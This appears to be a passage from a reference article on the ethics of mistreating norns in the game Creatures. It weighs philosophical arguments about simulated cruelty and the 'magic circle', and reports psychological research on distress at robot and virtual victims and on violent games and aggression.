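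A norn doesn't depict any real individual, so it is harder to say whom a norn torturer has an attitude towards. It might be small, trusting animals in general, children, or nobody. AntiNorn said he wanted to liven up a "cutesy" community, which suggests that his targets were other players. On Bartel's account, he would then have to answer for his attitude towards them.

Acts that look the same on screen can also differ morally because the players' motives differ. Bartel told a commenter that he saw nothing wrong with a player reluctantly killing a saintly character to get a valuable item. By the same reasoning, a player does nothing wrong by slapping a norn to keep it away from poisonous toadstools, or by starving one out of curiosity about its chemistry.

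Another commenter suggested that Bartel's examples seem wrong mainly because people make them public. Bartel replied that a player who secretly enjoys the violence out of hatred still has a bad attitude. The commenter who had asked about the saintly character imagined discovering that a friend had secretly spent over a thousand hours killing a game character that looked like him, which would be more alarming than doing it as a joke at a party. A website openly meant to shock people may therefore reveal less about its owner's character than a secret hobby.

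In *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, Tillson (2018) takes the stricter position that simulating a wrong always counts against an action, though other considerations may outweigh it. This objection does not apply to reading about a murder in a novel. It would count against torturing norns whatever the player's motive, provided that the cruelty is simulated, which it is not if norns can suffer.

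### Is play exempt from ordinary morality?

Defenders of violent games often reply that play has its own rules. The historian Johan Huizinga described games as happening inside a "magic circle". A rugby player, for example, may tackle an opponent in a way that would be assault in the street. *Getting away with murder* (Ryland, 2019) describes how some writers extend this idea to video games and conclude that nothing done inside one is open to moral judgement.

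Ryland rejects this for online games in which people control the characters. She argues that killing another player's character can be wrong if it exploits that player in a way they could not consent to, for example because they do not yet know the rules. Nobody controls a norn, so her argument does not cover ordinary norn torture. It might cover someone who e-mailed another player a norn with a hidden fatal gene, unlike AntiNorn, who advertised that his norns were damaged.

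Rugby is a poor model for norn torture in any case, because rugby players have agreed to be tackled. The rules of rugby also do not stop a tackle from hurting. If norns could suffer, calling their torture a game would not excuse it, just as bullfighting's rules do not help the bull. If norns cannot suffer, the magic circle may protect a player's actions from moral criticism, but it probably does not protect the attitudes that Bartel criticises, because players hold those attitudes before and after the game.

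The rules of a game may also affect what players learn from it. In *Are games about torture evil?*, the game designer Raph Koster argues that players soon look past ordinary game killings to the underlying problem, such as judging odds and collecting rewards. In the torture game he considers, players get more information by hurting the victim more, and they cannot easily tell true answers from false ones. He thinks such a game teaches players to go straight to the greatest cruelty. One commenter demanded evidence that players accept a game's model as true of anything beyond the game.

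*Creatures* does better than this by Koster's standard. Random slaps also discourage a norn from eating and resting, so players have to learn restraint, but only if they want a healthy one.

### What people feel when they watch or take part

Neely concludes that actions in a single-player game are wrong if they make the player less ethical, but she doubts players can always tell whether this is happening. Experiments can at least measure how people react.

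In a study published in 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues in Germany showed about 40 people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. In one video a person treated it affectionately, and in another a person tortured it. The viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video and felt worse afterwards. In a second study, 14 people had their brains scanned while they watched similar treatment of a human, a robot and an inanimate object. Affection towards the human and the robot produced similar brain activity, but the results for violence suggested more concern for the human than for the robot.

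In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues in London repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a computer-generated woman as the victim. The 34 volunteers knew she was not real. They gave her a memory test and were to give her a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her protest, 17 gave all 20 shocks and six stopped early. The other 11 communicated with her only by text, and all of them gave all 20 shocks.

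The difference in stopping could be chance. If seeing her had no effect, all six people who stopped would still have been in the larger group about 7.5 per cent of the time. But the volunteers who saw her also showed more bodily signs of stress, which fits the Pleo results and shows that people can be upset even when they know a victim is artificial.

This distress is evidence about the viewers, who reacted to how Pleo looked and sounded and would have reacted the same way to a puppet with no electronics. The anger over Tortured Norns is likewise not evidence about whether norns suffer. It does support Eagle Woman's narrower complaint, since scenes that upset adults may well upset a child who loves norns.

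### Does cruelty in games carry over?

Members of the newsgroup also feared that people who tortured norns would become more violent in real life. No one seems to have tested this directly, so the nearest evidence comes from research on violent games in general.

In a 2019 study, Simone Kühn and colleagues asked adults to play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3* or no game for two months. Of 208 statistical tests for harmful effects on aggression, empathy and related measures, only three gave the result that critics of violent games would predict, fewer than the ten or so expected by chance. Also in 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour in about 1,000 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They used official ratings to judge how violent the games were and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' behaviour.

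However, in 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games were slightly more likely to be physically aggressive later, even after accounting for how aggressive they had been at the start. A single study could easily miss an average effect this small. The effect could also reflect other differences between the young people that the researchers had not fully measured.

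These results make a large effect on ordinary players unlikely, but a small one is still disputed. They are weaker evidence about the few people who seek out cruelty to a creature that trusts them. Even if those people were found to be crueller to animals, they might have been so before they played.

In The Conversation's *You wouldn't hit a dog, so why kill one in Minecraft?*, Simon Coghlan and Lucy Sparrow argue that game violence against animals may be more problematic than game violence against humans. Real societies already routinely mistreat animals, so a game in which they are disposable may reinforce existing indifference. This danger is more plausible than a norn torturer turning to violent crime, but harder to detect, since the only sign might be a player's failure to object to how others treat animals.

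### What should players and designers do?

A player who accepts Tomasik's view has a weak reason not to hurt norns for fun, and a weak reason may be enough because the player loses almost nothing by stopping. Designers have more influence, because one decision about a punishment signal affects every copy of a creature. McClelland describes a proposal to avoid creating any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, but objects that people cannot agree on which systems are uncertain. The norn is a good example, because its designer was sure it was not conscious while some of its owners were sure it suffered.

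Bartel's argument is a reason for players to consider why they enjoy the cruelty, but not a reason to avoid discipline or experiments. If Koster is right, designers should make sure greater cruelty does not bring greater rewards.

Concern for other people is a reason for players to keep such material away from children, as the newsgroup's more tolerant critics asked, and for designers to think about how they portray animals. Coghlan and Sparrow praise *Red Dead Redemption*, in which a player who kills their own horse loses as many "honour" points as one who kills an innocent person.

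In the role-playing game *Arcanum*, a farmer asks the player to kill wild animals that are eating his crops, and a player who does so loses moral standing. Neely found this unconvincing because nothing else in the game explained why killing the animals was wrong. She reports the game researcher Miguel Sicart's objection that players may treat a moral score as just another number to manipulate, but thinks they may still reflect on their choices. In *Creatures*, a player who mistreats a norn loses no points but is left with a frightened animal that may not eat.
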